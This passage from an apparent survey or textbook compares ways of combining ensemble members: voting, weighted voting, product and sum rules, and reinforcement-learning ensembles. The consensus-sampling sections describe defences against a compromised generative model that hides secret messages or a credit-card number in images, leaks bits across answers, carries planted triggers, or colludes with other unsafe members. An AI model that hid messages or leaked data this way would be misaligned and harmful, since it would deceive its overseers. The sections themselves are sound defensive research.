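Breiman called such a classifier order-correct, and gave an example with two categories. Suppose 90% of inputs of a certain kind belong to category 1, and a classifier trained on a random sample of the data outputs category 1 for them with a probability of 60%. One classifier is then correct 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. A vote among very many of them always gives category 1 and is correct 90% of the time, the best that any classifier can do. If the probability is 40% instead of 60%, one classifier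 is correct 42% of the time, but the vote always gives category 2 and is correct only 10% of the time. Voting can therefore make poor classifiers worse, whereas averaging numbers never gives a larger squared error than the members' average squared error.

The same thing can happen with language models when a question has a tempting wrong answer. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) set aside the members that guess roughly at random. If more than half of the rest choose the tempting answer, the ensemble's accuracy approaches 0% as it grows. If fewer than half do, accuracy approaches 100%. Random guessing only slows this convergence, because the guesses don't favor any one answer.

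One remedy is to remove weak members before the vote. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, made many variants of one language model by giving each a fixed random preference for some words over others. They scored the variants on 200 examples and let the best 50 vote. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. Voting over ordinary random samples from the same model, without selection, reached 77.7%. With weaker models, skipping the selection lowered accuracy more, since more of the voters were unreliable.

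Voting also has a worst-case guarantee, but it is weaker than the one for averages. Seldin (2026) proves in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that a majority's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of its members, because at least half of the members are wrong whenever the majority is wrong. If the majority errs on 30% of inputs, the members' average error rate is at least 15%.

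A majority can do worse than every one of its members. Suppose three members are each wrong on 20% of inputs, and whenever one is wrong, exactly one other is wrong too. Two members are then wrong on 30% of inputs, so the majority's error rate is 30%. If the errors were independent, it would be 10.4%.

### Many possible answers

Even good members may disagree when they choose from a long list or write their answers freely. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, gave language models 1,500 descriptions of symptoms caused by 30 diseases. When the models chose from the 30 names, they were correct 95–97% of the time. When they could write any diagnosis, they agreed much less often and accuracy fell to 73–78%. Part of this fall came from the task being harder, because single models scored only 69–73% with free text. Chang and Chang consider voting usually sufficient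 for questions with up to five options, and recommend a structured debate between models when there are 20 or more.

Scattered votes also make a bad member more powerful. If four honest members give four different diagnoses, the fifth can make any of those diagnoses win, two votes to one, by voting for it.

One protection is to abstain, or return no answer, unless a minimum number of members agree. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues had 50 copies of a language model multiply numbers without showing their work. Raising the threshold increased the ensemble's accuracy from 61% to 88%, counting only the questions it answered. The ensemble answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, so its total number of correct answers can only stay the same or fall.

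If the five members are each correct 70% of the time and four of them must agree, the ensemble answers 56% of the questions, and 94% of its answers are correct. If one member is instead always wrong, the ensemble answers only 32% of the questions, and 74% of its answers are correct. The bad member does much of its harm by preventing the others from reaching four votes, and it can help produce a wrong answer only if at least three of the others are also wrong.

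### What counting throws away

A majority vote doesn't count how sure each member is. Suppose two members put the probability that someone is on the road at 45% and 48%, and a third, which has a clear view, puts it at 99%. The vote is two to one for driving on. Summing the probabilities would take the third member's confidence into account, but it would also let an overconfident member outweigh the others, which voting prevents.

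Majority voting also exaggerates proportions. Qi and colleagues used language models to predict how individual people voted, running the model several times for each person. In their example, 60% of a group voted for the Democrat, and 60% of the runs for each person predict the Democrat. Counting all the runs gives the correct share of 60%. Taking the majority of each person's runs assigns everyone to the Democrat, so the predicted share is 100%, an error of 40 percentage points.

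The effect was small in the data on three US presidential elections. Switching from majorities to averages of the runs changed the error for any group by at most 1.5 points. The models seldom gave different answers to the same prompt, so the two rules produced similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of people. When the members do disagree, a majority vote is still the wrong way to estimate a share, however many runs there are.

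### Weighted voting

Equal votes are the best choice only when the members are equally reliable and make the same kinds of error, all the answers are equally likely beforehand, and all mistakes are equally bad (Nagananda, Varshney and Varshney, 2026, *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design*). If the members' reliabilities are known and differ, the best rule adds up logarithms of those reliabilities.

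For two equally likely answers the rule is simple. Suppose a member with accuracy p votes to brake. If braking is correct, it casts this vote with probability p, and if not, with probability 1 − p. Its vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of braking by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply the odds one after another, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best weight for each vote is

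$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A member with 50% accuracy gets a weight of 0, since its vote carries no information. A member with accuracy below 50% gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer, and one known to be always wrong would be as useful as one that is always correct.

One reliable member can rightly outvote several weak ones. Suppose one member is correct 95% of the time and four are correct 60% of the time. In a weighted vote, the first has a weight of 2.94 and the others have 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. If the reliable member votes to drive on and the other four vote to brake, the odds favour driving on by 19 to 5.06, a probability of 79%. A plain majority vote would side with the four. It would be correct 80.4% of the time overall, while the weighted vote is correct 95% of the time because it always follows the reliable member.

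How bad each mistake would be can still change the decision. There is a 21% chance that someone is on the road, and hitting a person is far worse than stopping unnecessarily, so the car should brake. Nagananda and colleagues' rule accounts for this by choosing the answer with the smallest expected loss, which may not be the most probable one.

Weighting the votes restores some of the influence that a plain majority takes away from a single member. One member cannot change the result of a weighted vote if the winning side's lead exceeds twice that member's weight, but no lead in this ensemble is large enough to stop the reliable member from doing so. If that member is hacked and always votes for the wrong answer, the weighted vote is always wrong, while a plain majority is still correct 47.5% of the time. Overestimating a member's reliability causes a milder version of the same problem. A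 member that by chance answers 20 out of 20 test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. A common precaution is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong one, which reduces the weight to 3.04, still enough to outvote seven members that are each 60% accurate.

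## Combining probability distributions

If the members output probabilities, a combining rule can use their confidence, which a majority vote ignores. Suppose the car has to decide between A, the road is clear, and B, someone is on it. Four members give A a probability of 0.55, and the fifth gives it 0. A wins the vote four to one, and the median probability of A, 0.55, also favours A. The mean is 0.44, so averaging favours B. The product of the five probabilities for A is 0, whatever the other four members output.

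If the fifth member has a dirty lens and the road is clear, the vote and the median are right, and the other two rules stop the car unnecessarily. But under the vote or the median, the car hits a person in the road if only the fifth member has a clear view.

In the second case, voting ignores how confident each member is. Suppose the members' probabilities are accurate, their evidence is independent, and A and B are equally likely beforehand. Four members that each give A a probability of 0.55 together multiply the odds in favour of A by (0.55/0.45)⁴ ≈ 2.23, making A 69% likely. If the fifth member gives A a probability of 0.01, it divides the odds by 99, and A becomes 2.2% likely. The vote still picks A and is wrong in about 98 of 100 such cases. The mean picks B, but it gives A a probability of 0.44, which greatly understates the evidence for B.

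### Six rules from one formula

Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, derived the common rules from one starting point. Each member examines a different description of the same input, such as a person's face and the same person's voice, and the descriptions are independent once the correct answer is known. The best choice is then the answer w with the largest value of

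$$P(w)^{-(n-1)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w\mid x_i)$$

Here P(w) is the prior probability of the answer, before anyone looks at the input, and P(w | xᵢ) is member i's probability after examining its description xᵢ. Every member's probability already includes the prior, so the product counts the prior n times, and the first factor removes the extra copies.

This correction can greatly change the result. Suppose someone is on the road in 1% of situations, and two independent sensors each output 10%. Each sensor raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. Together they raise the odds by a factor of 121, to 121:99, or a probability of 55%. The average of the two outputs is still 10%. When all answers are equally likely beforehand, the first factor in the rule is the same for each answer, so the rule only compares products.

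The sum rule needs a further assumption, that no member moves far from the prior. Each member's probability is then P(w)(1 + δᵢ), where δᵢ is small. Multiplying the brackets together gives 1 plus the sum of the δᵢ, plus products of two or more δᵢ, which are small enough to drop. With equal priors, the remaining sum is largest for the answer with the highest average probability. Kittler and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic in most applications, since a useful member does move far from the prior, as in the sensor example, where δ is 9.

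The other four rules approximate or replace the product and sum rules. The minimum rule replaces a product of probabilities with its smallest factor, which is never smaller than the product. The maximum rule likewise replaces an average with its largest term, which is never smaller than the average. The median rule replaces the average with the median because a single outlier can distort an average. A majority vote is the sum rule applied after each member's most probable answer is set to 1 and its other answers to 0.

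| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (sum) | 0.44 | 0.56 | B |
| Product | 0 | 0.041 | B |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.45 | B |
| Maximum | 0.55 | 1 | B |
| Median | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| Majority vote | 4 | 1 | A |

With two answers and an odd number of members, the median always agrees with the vote, because the middle probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when most of them do. With more answers, they can differ. Suppose three members give A probabilities of 0.40, 0.34 and 0, and give B probabilities of 0.39, 0.33 and 0.90, with the rest going to a third answer. A wins the vote two to one, but B has the higher median, 0.39 to 0.34.

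### Why one member can veto a product

If one member gives an answer a probability of 0, the product does too, however strongly the other members favour that answer. A probability close to 0 can also override the others. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and four of five members give A a probability of 0.9. If the fifth gives A 0.001, the product still favours A, at 87%. If the fifth gives A 0.0001, the product favours B, and A falls to 40%. The same change lowers the mean probability of A by less than 0.0002. A product is therefore reliable only if its members estimate very small probabilities accurately, which is hard to learn because the events are rare.

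Kittler and colleagues worked out how an error in a member's probability spreads. Let Pᵢ be the probability that member i should have given an answer, and eᵢ its error. If the errors are small, the answer's score under each rule is multiplied by

$$\text{product: } 1+\sum_{i}\frac{e_i}{P_i}\qquad\qquad \text{sum: } 1+\frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i P_i}$$

The product rule enlarges each member's error by dividing it by a probability below 1. The sum rule divides the errors by the sum of all the members' probabilities. For the most likely answer, this sum usually exceeds 1, so the errors shrink. Suppose four members correctly give an answer a probability of 0.5, and the fifth gives it 0.01 instead of the correct 0.05. The fifth member's error lowers the product by 80% and the sum by about 2%. Kittler and colleagues suggest this may be why the sum rule did well in their experiments even though it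 rests on the least realistic assumptions.

A simple way to limit one member's veto is to raise any probability below some floor, such as 0.01, to that floor. When there are two possible answers, one member can then shift the odds by a factor of at most 99. Four members that each give the other answer a probability of 0.9 have combined odds of 6,561 to 1, enough to outweigh that member.

### Tests on digits, faces and voices

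In their larger experiment, Kittler and colleagues used handwritten digits from the envelopes of undeliverable US mail. They trained four classifiers on 18,468 images and tested them on another 2,213. The first classifier broke each digit into lines, curves and loops. The second fitted bell curves to the grey levels of a 10 × 10 grid, and the third, a neural network, took the same grid as input. The fourth was a hidden Markov model, which treats the rows and columns of an image as a sequence.

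| Classifier or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Lines, curves and loops | 90.85% |
| Neural network | 93.2% |
| Bell curves | 93.93% |
| Hidden Markov model | 94.77% |
| Median | 98.19% |
| Sum | 98.05% |
| Majority vote | 97.96% |
| Maximum | 93.93% |
| Minimum | 86.00% |
| Product | 84.69% |

The median, the sum and the vote differ by about five images in total, too few to rank them. The product got about 300 fewer images right than these rules, and did worse than each individual classifier, because of the veto. Kittler and colleagues list 20 images that the hidden Markov model got wrong and the sum rule corrected, and in 15 of them the model gave the true digit a probability of 0.00. For one handwritten zero, the other three classifiers gave the correct answer 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00. When a digit matched none of the stored shapes of the classifier based on lines and loops, that classifier output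 0 for all ten digits, which made all ten products 0 but added nothing to the sums.

Their other experiment checked the identity of 37 people from a frontal picture of the face, the profile and the voice. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly rejects genuine people as often as it wrongly accepts impostors. The rate was 1.4% for voice alone, 8.5% for the profile and 12.2% for the frontal picture. Combining all three with the sum rule lowered it to 0.7%, compared with 1.2% for the median, 1.4% for the product, 4.5% for the minimum and 12.2% for the maximum. Adding two much weaker members to voice thus halved its error under the sum rule. However, with only 37 genuine claims, one wrong rejection is 2.7% of them, so the order of the leading rules is uncertain.

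The two experiments also differ in how well they meet the theory's conditions. For the identity checks, Kittler and colleagues found only weak correlations between most measurements of the face, the profile and the voice. They could not test this for the digits because of staff changes.

### When each rule wins

The product isn't always a poor choice. Van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition by Combined Classifiers*, combined four classifiers of 2,000 digits from the maps of a Dutch utility company. Each classifier used a different set of measurements. One set mixed measurements on very different scales, which misleads a nearest-neighbour classifier because the largest numbers dominate the distances it compares. The table gives the error rates of the combined classifiers with this fault, after it was fixed, and with a different type of classifier that draws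 straight boundaries.

| Rule | Nearest-neighbour, one badly scaled | Nearest-neighbour, repaired | Straight boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Mean | 3.8% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Product | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Median | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Majority vote | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

The badly scaled member made the mean worse than the best single classifier, but it did not affect the median. It hardly changed the vote either, but the vote was worse than the best member in all three columns. Two of the four sets of measurements ignore rotation, so classifiers using them cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9, and a vote counts them as much as the others. The product was clearly best for classifiers with straight boundaries. Van Breukelen and colleagues suggest that nearest-neighbour classifiers produce more outliers among their probabilities, which hurt a product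 most.

The choice between sums and votes depends mainly on how often members make very large errors. Kittler and Alkoot (2003), in *Sum versus vote fusion in multiple classifier systems*, proved that the sum always beats the vote when there are two possible answers and the members are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors. In simulations with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, the vote could do better.

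Suppose each of five members gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on average, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.2. Accuracy is then 69% for a single member, 83% for a majority vote of the five, and 87% for the average of their probabilities. Averaging is more accurate because it uses the members' confidence.

The Cauchy distribution is the standard example of heavy tails. It resembles a bell curve, but its extreme values are so common that an average of any number of Cauchy errors varies as much as a single one. If each member has such errors and is right 75% of the time, the average of 5,000 members is still right only 75% of the time, while a majority vote of five is right 90% of the time and a vote of 25 more than 99%. This extreme case applies only to unbounded scores, not to probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. But members that often output wrong probabilities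 near 0 or 1 also weaken averaging relative to voting.

For large ensembles, a 2006 paper in *Pattern Recognition* likewise found that the average works best under normal errors and the median works best under Cauchy errors. The average's advantage under normal errors is modest. In a large ensemble, the median's typical error is about 1.25 times the average's, so the median needs about 57% more members to be as accurate.

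In *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, Alkoot and Kittler found that adding a weaker classifier made the vote worse but did not affect the sum. If the weaker classifier's probabilities are close to even, they barely change the sum, but its vote counts as much as any other. Averaging therefore protects against a member that is nearly guessing, while voting protects against one that is confidently wrong.

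### Why a mixture inherits one bad member

The rules so far pick the best answer from a short list. A language model or image generator has too many possible outputs to list, so it draws one at random according to their probabilities. An ensemble can do the same by picking a member at random and returning that member's output. The resulting distribution is a mixture, the average of the members' distributions. If one of three members always produces something harmful, the mixture will do so at least a third of the time.

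Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, looked for a rule that avoids this even when nobody can recognise the harmful outputs, such as a picture that hides a secret message or a long program with a planted security hole. Some hidden messages provably cannot be detected from the output alone. Comparing the models' probabilities can still reveal them, because the model that hid the message gives its output a much higher probability than the other models do.

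A first solution is to take the median of the members' probabilities for each possible output, then rescale the medians so that they add up to 1. Suppose three models each choose among four texts, three harmless and one unsafe. Two of the models usually produce a harmless text, and the third always produces the unsafe one.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mixture | Rescaled median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
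| Text 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.375 |
| Text 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.375 |
| Text 3 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.225 |
| Unsafe text | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.343 | 0.025 |

The median lowers the probability of the unsafe text from 34.3% to 2.5%. Rescaling the medians to sum to 1 requires adding them up over all outputs, which is easy for four texts but infeasible for all possible texts. Kalai and colleagues know of no efficient way to sample from the median distribution. Its guarantee also requires a majority of the members to be safe.

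### Consensus sampling step by step

Their algorithm only needs to be able to draw an output from each member and compute the probability that each member gives to any output. The user chooses s, the number of members to trust, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The user doesn't need to know which members to trust.

1. Pick one of the k members at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that every member gives to this output, and sort these probabilities.
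3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k values.
4. If the output fails, start again. After R failures, abstain.

In the example, with s = 2, Text 1 has probabilities 0, 0.30 and 0.50. The two smallest average 0.15 and all three average 0.267, so the algorithm accepts Text 1 with probability 56%. For the unsafe text, the averages are 0.015 and 0.343, so the algorithm accepts it with probability 4%.

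The chance of returning an unsafe output in R attempts is at most R times the average risk of the s safest members, where a member's risk is its chance of producing an unsafe output. In one attempt, the chance of drawing a particular output is the average of the probabilities that all k members give it. Multiplying this by the acceptance ratio gives the chance of drawing and accepting the output, which equals the average of the s smallest probabilities. That average can't exceed the average over any fixed group of s members, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe outputs and all R attempts gives the bound. The proof doesn't require a list of unsafe outputs, and the bound holds whatever the other members do.

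| Attempts (R) | Algorithm abstains | Algorithm returns the unsafe text | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 3.7% | 15% |

In the example, the two safest models have an average risk of 1.5%. More attempts reduce abstention and raise the risk, although here the risk never exceeds 3.7% for any R. Kalai and colleagues proved that this trade-off is the best possible in the worst case, so no other rule can abstain less often without weakening the guarantee.

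The choice of s determines how much influence a single member has. If s equals k, the algorithm accepts every output and is identical to the mixture. If s is 1, only the smallest probability counts, and one member can force the algorithm to abstain by giving 0 to everything the others produce. One member has the same veto under the minimum rule, but in the digit experiment the veto led to a wrong digit instead of an abstention.

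The guarantee is useful only when the safe members' risk is much lower than 1/R. Kalai and colleagues showed this with artificial 64-bit strings in which one of three sources hid a message. A safe source produces a one-bit message by chance half the time, so the algorithm had little basis for rejecting it. Longer messages are less likely to appear by chance, so the algorithm suppressed them more strongly.

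### Overlap and the image test

The chance of abstaining depends on the overlap between the safe members. For two members, the overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.79. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and members that never produce the same output have an overlap of 0. If a majority of the members are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most (1 − overlap/s)^R. With two safe members out of three (s = 2), an overlap of 0.2 and ten attempts (R = 10), this bound is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

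Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available model. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in every image. Its images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. The test used 30 prompts, such as a lighthouse during a storm, and s was 2. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

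| Method | Abstains | Returns an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

With 30 prompts, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. Kalai and colleagues present the test as a sanity check, and it was easy in two ways. The bad source gave its own image a probability of 1 and all others 0, which made it conspicuous. The two good sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. Here the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%, and the results fit these within their intervals. The test therefore confirms the mechanism but provides no evidence about different models that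 write long texts.

Long texts are the main difficulty because small differences in style accumulate. Suppose two safe models choose between two punctuation marks, one with odds of 60 to 40 and the other with odds of 40 to 60. Their overlap is 0.8 on one choice but below 0.02 on 200 independent choices. If a third member assigns probability 0 to all their texts, the algorithm would still abstain more than 40% of the time after 100 attempts, and the guarantee would have weakened to 100 times the safe members' risk. Real models may overlap more, since a good model tends to keep using the same punctuation. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between language models trained in the same way.

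Overlap is more likely when answers are short or tightly constrained, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models give short hints to one small, trusted model, which then writes the answer. They leave this mostly to future work.

The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues proved that a bad member can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or 2.3 bits when R is 4. The hidden card number had 67 bits, so in the worst case a bad member could leak it over about 29 answers. The safe members must also stay safe on the prompt being answered. To defeat the guarantee with a hidden trigger, an attacker must plant it in more than k − s models, but some prompts that bypass safety training work on many models at once.

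### Checking agreement word by word

Another way around the low overlap of long texts is to combine the members' probabilities for each next token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces in one step. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum for models fine-tuned on data from different suppliers, any of which might have introduced unwanted behaviour. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 1%, and one supplier's data raises it to 9% while the other's leaves it unchanged. The mean is 5%. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two, is 3%, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 can only raise it. The minimum is 1% before rescaling. One member can suppress an answer under either the geometric mean or the minimum, but only the minimum stops one member from promoting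 an answer.

Rescaling can undo this protection when the members disagree. Suppose one model gives the first of three words 0.98 and another gives the second word 0.98, and both give every other word 0.01. The minimum is 0.01 for all three, so rescaling raises each to 1/3, including the third word, which both models gave only 0.01. Narang and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids this case. It changes the original model's probability only if all the fine-tuned models move it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes.

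In one test by Narang and colleagues, two models learned from different data to end every answer with a joke. Each also learned an unwanted habit: one started its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The researchers had the two models generate new training answers by consensus and trained a fresh model on those answers. The fresh model mostly kept the jokes and dropped the prefixes. However, agreement on each token does not bound the risk of a complete text, because a harmful text can consist of words that are each plausible in context.

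### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant of consensus sampling without abstention. The algorithm stores every rejected output. After R rejections, it keeps up to s stored outputs with the highest acceptance ratios and returns the one whose k − s highest probabilities have the largest sum.

The guarantee gains a second term, the chance that all R attempts fail multiplied by the chance that the fallback output is unsafe. The chance that all attempts fail shrinks quickly when overlap is high. In the example with three models, the variant with R = 5 returns the unsafe text 5.4% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the original, which abstains 7.5% of the time. With R = 1, the variant always returns the first output it draws, so it is the same as the mixture, with a risk of 34%. When overlap is low, most answers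 come from the fallback, which the original bound does not cover.

The paper's simulations used distributions based on three language models, with fewer than half of the members unsafe. The "safe rate" is the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe member, so abstentions lower it. The variant raised the safe rate from the original's 20.4% to 82.9% and cut the abstention rate from 71.8% to 0. When the unsafe members colluded by giving ordinary answers probabilities near zero, the safe rate was 1.5% for the original and 67.9% for the variant.

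Those figures also imply that the original returned an answer from an unsafe member in about 8% of runs, or 16% under collusion, and the variant did so in 17%, or 32% under collusion. The variant answers far more questions, but it also returns an answer from an attacker-controlled member about twice as often. The original is safer when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as with a program that may contain a planted security hole.

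## Agents with a few possible actions: votes against averaged value estimates

An ensemble of agents choosing among a few actions, such as steering left, braking or steering right, can count its members' favourite actions or average their Q-values. The two methods can lead to different actions.

*Ensemble Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (Wiering and van Hasselt, 2008) combined five learning algorithms in one agent. Three of them, Q-learning, Sarsa and QV-learning, estimate Q-values. The other two, actor-critic and ACLA, learn action preferences that are not estimates of reward. The paper therefore combined the members' policies, not their values, in four ways.

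- Majority voting gives each member one vote for its favourite action.
- Rank voting gives m − 1 points to a member's favourite among m actions, m − 2 to its second choice, and so on down to 0.
- Boltzmann addition adds up the members' probabilities for each action.
- Boltzmann multiplication multiplies these probabilities.

The four rules were tested on five mazes, most of which changed over time or hid part of the surroundings from the agent. Multiplication and majority voting significantly outperformed the single algorithms and also did better than the other two rules.

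The name Boltzmann refers to the usual way of turning Q-values into probabilities. In a given state, member i chooses action a with the probability

$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{e^{Q_i(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_i(b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how much the agent experiments. At a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest value.

### Order and size

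Chourasia and Singla (2019), in *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory*, treat the members as voters and the actions as candidates, and match each rule to a known voting system. Majority voting is a plurality election. Rank voting is the Borda count, which gives each candidate points according to its position in a voter's ranking. Averaging Q-values is an election in which voters score each candidate and the highest total wins.

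The plurality election and the Borda count are ordinal because they use only the order of a member's values, so changing the values without changing their order does not affect the result. Averaging is cardinal because it also uses the size of the values.

Multiplying Boltzmann probabilities is cardinal too, and it is averaging in disguise. The denominator in the formula is the same for every action, so at a common temperature

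$$\prod_{i}\pi_i(a) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i}Q_i(a)\right)$$

and the action with the largest product is the one with the highest average Q-value. Adding the probabilities falls between voting and averaging. A member's probabilities sum to 1, so it can never contribute more than one vote. But larger Q-values make its probabilities more extreme, and it then casts something close to a whole vote where the other members split theirs.

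### One member with values ten times larger

Suppose a car has to avoid a fallen tree. Five members each estimate the value of three actions, and the fifth was trained on rewards ten times larger than the others'.

| Member | Left | Brake | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 60 |

Four members consider steering right the worst option. The rules give these scores, with τ = 1 for the probabilities.

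| Rule | Left | Brake | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Q-value | 7.8 | 12.8 | 13.2 | Right |
| Majority vote | 3 | 1 | 1 | Left |
| Rank vote | 7 | 6 | 2 | Left |
| Sum of probabilities | 2.83 | 1.16 | 1.01 | Left |
| Average, fifth member divided by 10 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 2.4 | Left |

Under averaging, only the differences between a member's values affect the choice. Adding 100 to all three of the fifth member's values would raise every average by 20 and leave the choice unchanged, but multiplying them by 10 would make its preferences count ten times as much.

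Dividing each member's values by their typical spread over many states corrects the average and keeps information that a vote discards, such as the fact that member 3 only slightly prefers braking. But this works only if each member's scale is the same in every state. If the fifth member's values are ordinary in most states and enormous in this one, its typical spread is ordinary too, so the average still picks the action "right".

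Rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 in every state would limit the damage, but it would also exaggerate small differences, since 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02 would become 0, 0.5 and 1. Ranking has the same drawback with three actions, because it gives those values 0, 1 and 2 points.

Members' value estimates can differ in scale when designers add hints to the reward, such as extra reward for progress towards a goal. A hint that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large distracts the agent from its task. In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) avoided searching for the right size by training members with hints of many sizes on the same experience. The members then voted, so none could dominate through the size of its values. This ensemble did at least as well as one whose hints had the best sizes, and majority and rank voting did not differ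 significantly.

### Where counting favourites goes wrong

Majority voting can fail when several actions are equally good. Van Hasselt (2011), in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with ten members and four actions, three of them optimal. Six members vote for optimal actions and four vote for the suboptimal one. If the six split their votes evenly, each optimal action gets two votes and the suboptimal action wins with four.

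A rank vote uses each member's full ordering of the actions, not only its first choice, so it can find a compromise. Suppose two of five members rank the actions left, brake, right, another two rank them right, brake, left, and the fifth ranks them brake, right, left. In a majority vote, left and right tie with two votes each. In a rank vote that gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, braking wins with 6 points to 5 for right and 4 for left.

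A drawback of ranking is that one member's influence grows with the number of actions. With six actions, suppose four of five members put left first and braking second, which gives left 20 points and braking 16. If the fifth member puts braking first and left last, braking wins with 21 points. Under majority voting, left would have won four to one. Ranking protects against a member with huge value estimates, but not fully against one that orders the actions badly or dishonestly.

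### The pole-balancing experiment

Hans and Udluft compared majority voting with averaging Q-values on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. At each step the controller could push the cart left or right with a force of 50 newtons or not push at all, and random noise of up to 10 newtons altered the force. The training data came from episodes with randomly chosen actions, in which the pole fell after about six steps. They made 50 separate data sets each of 25, 50 and 100 episodes, or roughly 150, 300 and 600 observations.

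The researchers used two network designs. The small one had two hidden layers of five neurons each. The deep one had eight hidden layers of ten neurons, each also connected directly to the output. Networks of the same design differed in their random starting point and in which 70% of the data they trained on. The researchers ran every finished policy 100 times and counted it as successful if it could repeatedly balance the pole for 3,000 steps.

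The table gives the paper's counts of successful policies out of 50 rather than its percentages, some of which are wrong (39 of 50 appears as 72%, for example). Where there are two numbers, the first is for voting and the second for averaging.

| Members | 25 episodes | 50 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 small | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| 1 deep | 14 | 22 | 24 |
| 5 small | 28 / 31 | 38 / 36 | 43 / 43 |
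| 10 small | 32 / 31 | 37 / 32 | 45 / 48 |
| 15 small | 33 / 36 | 38 / 31 | 46 / 49 |
| 20 small | 34 / 34 | 37 / 35 | 48 / 50 |
| 5 deep | 24 / 24 | 26 / 37 | 37 / 36 |
| 10 deep | 30 / 31 | 35 / 33 | 45 / 40 |
| 15 deep | 30 / 29 | 37 / 37 | 45 / 41 |
| 20 deep | 32 / 30 | 40 / 37 | 48 / 42 |
| 5 small, 5 deep | 33 / 30 | 36 / 31 | 47 / 43 |
| 10 small, 10 deep | 37 / 31 | 43 / 39 | 50 / 43 |
| 15 small, 15 deep | 36 / 31 | 43 / 40 | 50 / 44 |
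| 20 small, 20 deep | 39 / 33 | 45 / 40 | 50 / 44 |

Almost every ensemble beat a single network under either rule. Which rule did better depended on the member networks. With only small networks, voting won five of the twelve comparisons, averaging won five, and two were ties. With only deep networks, voting won eight and averaging won two. With ensembles of both, voting won all twelve.

A single comparison between the two rules can mislead. With 40 mixed networks and 100 episodes, voting succeeded all 50 times and averaging 44 times. With 20 small networks and 100 episodes, averaging succeeded all 50 times and voting 48 times. If the two rules were equally good and the policies independent, all six failures in the first comparison would fall under the same rule about 3% of the time, and both failures in the second would do so about half the time. So only the first comparison gives much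 evidence of a difference.

### Two explanations for the voting advantage

Hans and Udluft suggest two reasons why voting did better. The networks' Q-functions may have different ranges, so some count for more in the average, or a single very bad Q-function may dominate the average.

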